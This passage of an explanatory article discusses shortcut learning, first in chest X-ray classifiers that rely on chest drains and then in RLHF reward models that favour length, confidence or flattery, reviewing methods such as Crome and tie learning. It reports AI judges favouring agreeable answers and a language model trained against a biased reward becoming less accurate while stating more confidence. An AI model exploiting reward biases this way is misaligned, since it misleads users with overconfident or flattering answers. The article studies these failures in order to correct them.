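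If the common rate is 50%, the correction divides the odds by three for patients with drains and multiplies them by three for the rest. For a patient with a drain and a score of 60%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. For a patient with no drain and a score of 40%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2, a probability of 67%, so the untreated patient now ranks higher.

This was tested on CheXpert images with a similar link between drains and disease. The table shows the AUROC for different comparisons between patients with and without a collapsed lung.

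| Patient with a collapse | Patient without a collapse | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a drain | No drain | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| No drain | Has a drain | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The paper reports that recalibration lowered the first figure from 0.995 to 0.73 and raised the second to the same value. The second figure matters more for finding untreated patients, and its rise shows that the network had learned something about the disease as well as the drain.

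However, the correction normally preserves the order of patients within each group, so it can't help the model identify which untreated patients have a collapsed lung. In a queue of unread X-rays with no drains, it would leave the ranking unchanged but raise every score, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would detect more collapses but also sound more often for healthy patients.

The hospital also has to know whether each new patient has a drain. The study's drain labels came mostly from software that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, although the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. They tested the correction on only 100 images.

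The study also shows that freezing a network doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts. The researchers froze two large pretrained image models and trained only a small classifier on top of each. For one, MedImageInsight, the AUROC was 0.90 when relying on the drain gave the right answer and 0.64 when it gave the wrong one. The model's features evidently already contained information about drains that the classifier could use, so Jabbour's method depends on what the network learned before freezing. After recalibration, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.89 respectively, which suggests that the correction went too far and gave untreated patients scores that were too high.

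### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

A rater's habit leaves no separate mark like a drain, so developers often try to correct it by adding comparisons that show the reward model what should and shouldn't matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to a question should have, such as accuracy.
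2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
3. The researchers also put pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties.

One answer to a question about riding a bicycle with a cracked frame explains that the frame could break, and a rewritten version leaves out the warning. The first is more accurate but also longer, so a reward model could learn to prefer it for either reason. The same two answers are useless for a question about how to poach an egg, so there the label is a tie. A reward model that favours the longer answer then has a higher training error, because the error for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

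The researchers tested Crome on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, using a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. The model picked the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs. The largest gains over RRM were on safety (from 74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (from 87.3% to 94.4%). Results for chat were mixed. With a version of the model that scored each answer separately, Crome's accuracy on difficult chat questions was 65.8%, compared with 69.2% for RRM.

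Crome doesn't require anyone to list the raters' bad habits, but it assumes that a language model can identify what makes an answer good and change only that. If the language model favors agreeable answers, as the AI judges in earlier experiments did, its "improved" answers may be more agreeable and train the reward model to favor agreeableness too. Crome's gain over RRM also fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller language model, Gemma 3.

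Ties can also target a known habit. In the earlier example of edited chatbot drafts, a developer could pair each draft with a copy that differs only in its British spelling, and label the pair a tie. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Tie Learning* that collecting more of the original comparisons wouldn't help, because the new ones would contain the same pattern.

From a larger pool, their method picks the ties with the largest differences between the model's current scores for the two answers, because these ties give the strongest corrections. If m is the score difference, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.10 when m is 0.2, and 0.91 when m is 3. The developer can find the score differences just by running the model.

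In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to recommend one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, tended to favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in testing. With 500 ties chosen by this method, the model was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. In another experiment, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

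These gains come from choosing ties well, and the method assumes the developer already has a pool of reliable ones. A developer can easily remove emojis from an answer without changing its quality, but removing flattery is harder because the new version may also be less kind or less clear. Moya and colleagues do not solve the problem of making reliable ties.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the wanted features from the unwanted ones inside the model. In the simpler version, the developer records the unwanted feature, such as whether an answer begins by agreeing with the user. A network then represents each answer as two sets of numbers. The first set can vary with the recorded feature, while training pushes the second to be independent of it. The reward model uses only the second set.

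The researchers proved that the independent information is identifiable, meaning the data determine it uniquely except for how the numbers encode it. The proof assumes that changes in the recorded feature affect the unwanted set in sufficiently varied ways. It also assumes an ideal fit to the data, which real training only approximates.

A second version compares raters, so it doesn't need a record of the unwanted feature. If one rater likes long answers, another likes lists and both value accuracy, the method keeps only accuracy. The proof requires that no unwanted preference is common to all the raters, although such shared preferences do the most harm. If all the raters like flattery, for example, the method cannot use their choices to distinguish flattery from real quality.

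The experiments cover only the first version. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in the training data, then weakened or reversed that link in the test data. The new method's lowest accuracy on any test set was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a similar test on shoe reviews, where mentions of colour or size predicted the label, the new method's lowest accuracy was 60% and the ordinary model's was 31%. These are clear improvements, but 63% is still poor for a choice between two answers.

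The method can also discard useful information, because it keeps only what is independent of the unwanted feature. For example, if accurate answers tend to be longer, removing everything related to length may remove some of the evidence of accuracy.

### Does correcting one habit strengthen another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one unwanted feature from the reward doesn't stop training from exploiting the others, and may make it exploit them more.

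Suppose a reward model wrongly favours both long answers and confident ones. Long answers tend to sound less confident because qualifications add length. Let length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.5 between them. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, with k = 1 and normally distributed features, a reward of w per unit of one feature raises its average by w and lowers the other's average by 0.5w. The table shows what happens when the developer changes only the reward for length.

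| Reward per unit of length | Reward per unit of confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, and penalising length triples it, although the reward for confidence stays the same. Before the correction, each bias partly limited the other's effect.

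Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model with a public reward model and a penalty for each token. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

| | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
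| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model got many more of the open questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence close to their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

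It is less clear that the damage came from substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy and only four from the rise in confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. A strong length penalty might have harmed the model's factual answers in some other way. The size of the harm is also uncertain because the confidence interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52% and the experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

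The objection also affects how developers test a correction. The researchers examined a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. For five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But when a reward model picks the best of 64 answers, it compares only answers to the same question. Within questions, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One reward model's accuracy at picking correct answers to maths problems also fell, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

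A second method, which removes information about length from the reward model's internal numbers, did better. It weakened the correlation within questions for all five reward models and led four of them to pick better answers to general questions. Correcting a single bias can therefore work, but researchers need to check the answers that the corrected reward model selects or trains a language model to write.

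The researchers also proved that a test on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer. This is because the outcome also depends on which language model the developer trains. The proof constructs cases where the test fails but doesn't show how common they are. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out such a case.

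Crome's RewardBench results have this weakness because they come from fixed answers. Srivastava's group also used Crome to pick the best of 32 new answers. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and an ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. This is better evidence of an overall improvement, but a win rate doesn't measure whether the chosen answers were also more confident or more flattering.

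### When the clue is real evidence

A correction can remove something useful even when it doesn't strengthen another bias. Someone asking how to replace a bicycle frame probably needs a longer answer than someone asking whether a cracked frame is safe. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues on two ways to reduce length bias, one of which balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Both methods made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

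A chest drain is also real evidence of disease, because doctors rarely insert one without a reason. The effect of ignoring it depends on which patients the model sees. In Kina and Petersen's experiment, the correction would raise the overall AUROC by about 0.06 if drains were equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung. It would lower the AUROC by about 0.12 if, as in the training data, three-quarters of patients with a collapse and a quarter of the others had drains. In most comparisons between a patient with a collapse and one without, only the patient with the collapse would then have a drain.

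That loss matters to a researcher searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax, who has good reason to let the model use the drains. It matters much less in the emergency department, where hardly anyone has a drain yet. It doesn't matter on a ward where every patient has a drain and doctors want to know whose lung is still collapsed, because the presence of a drain can't distinguish those patients from the others.
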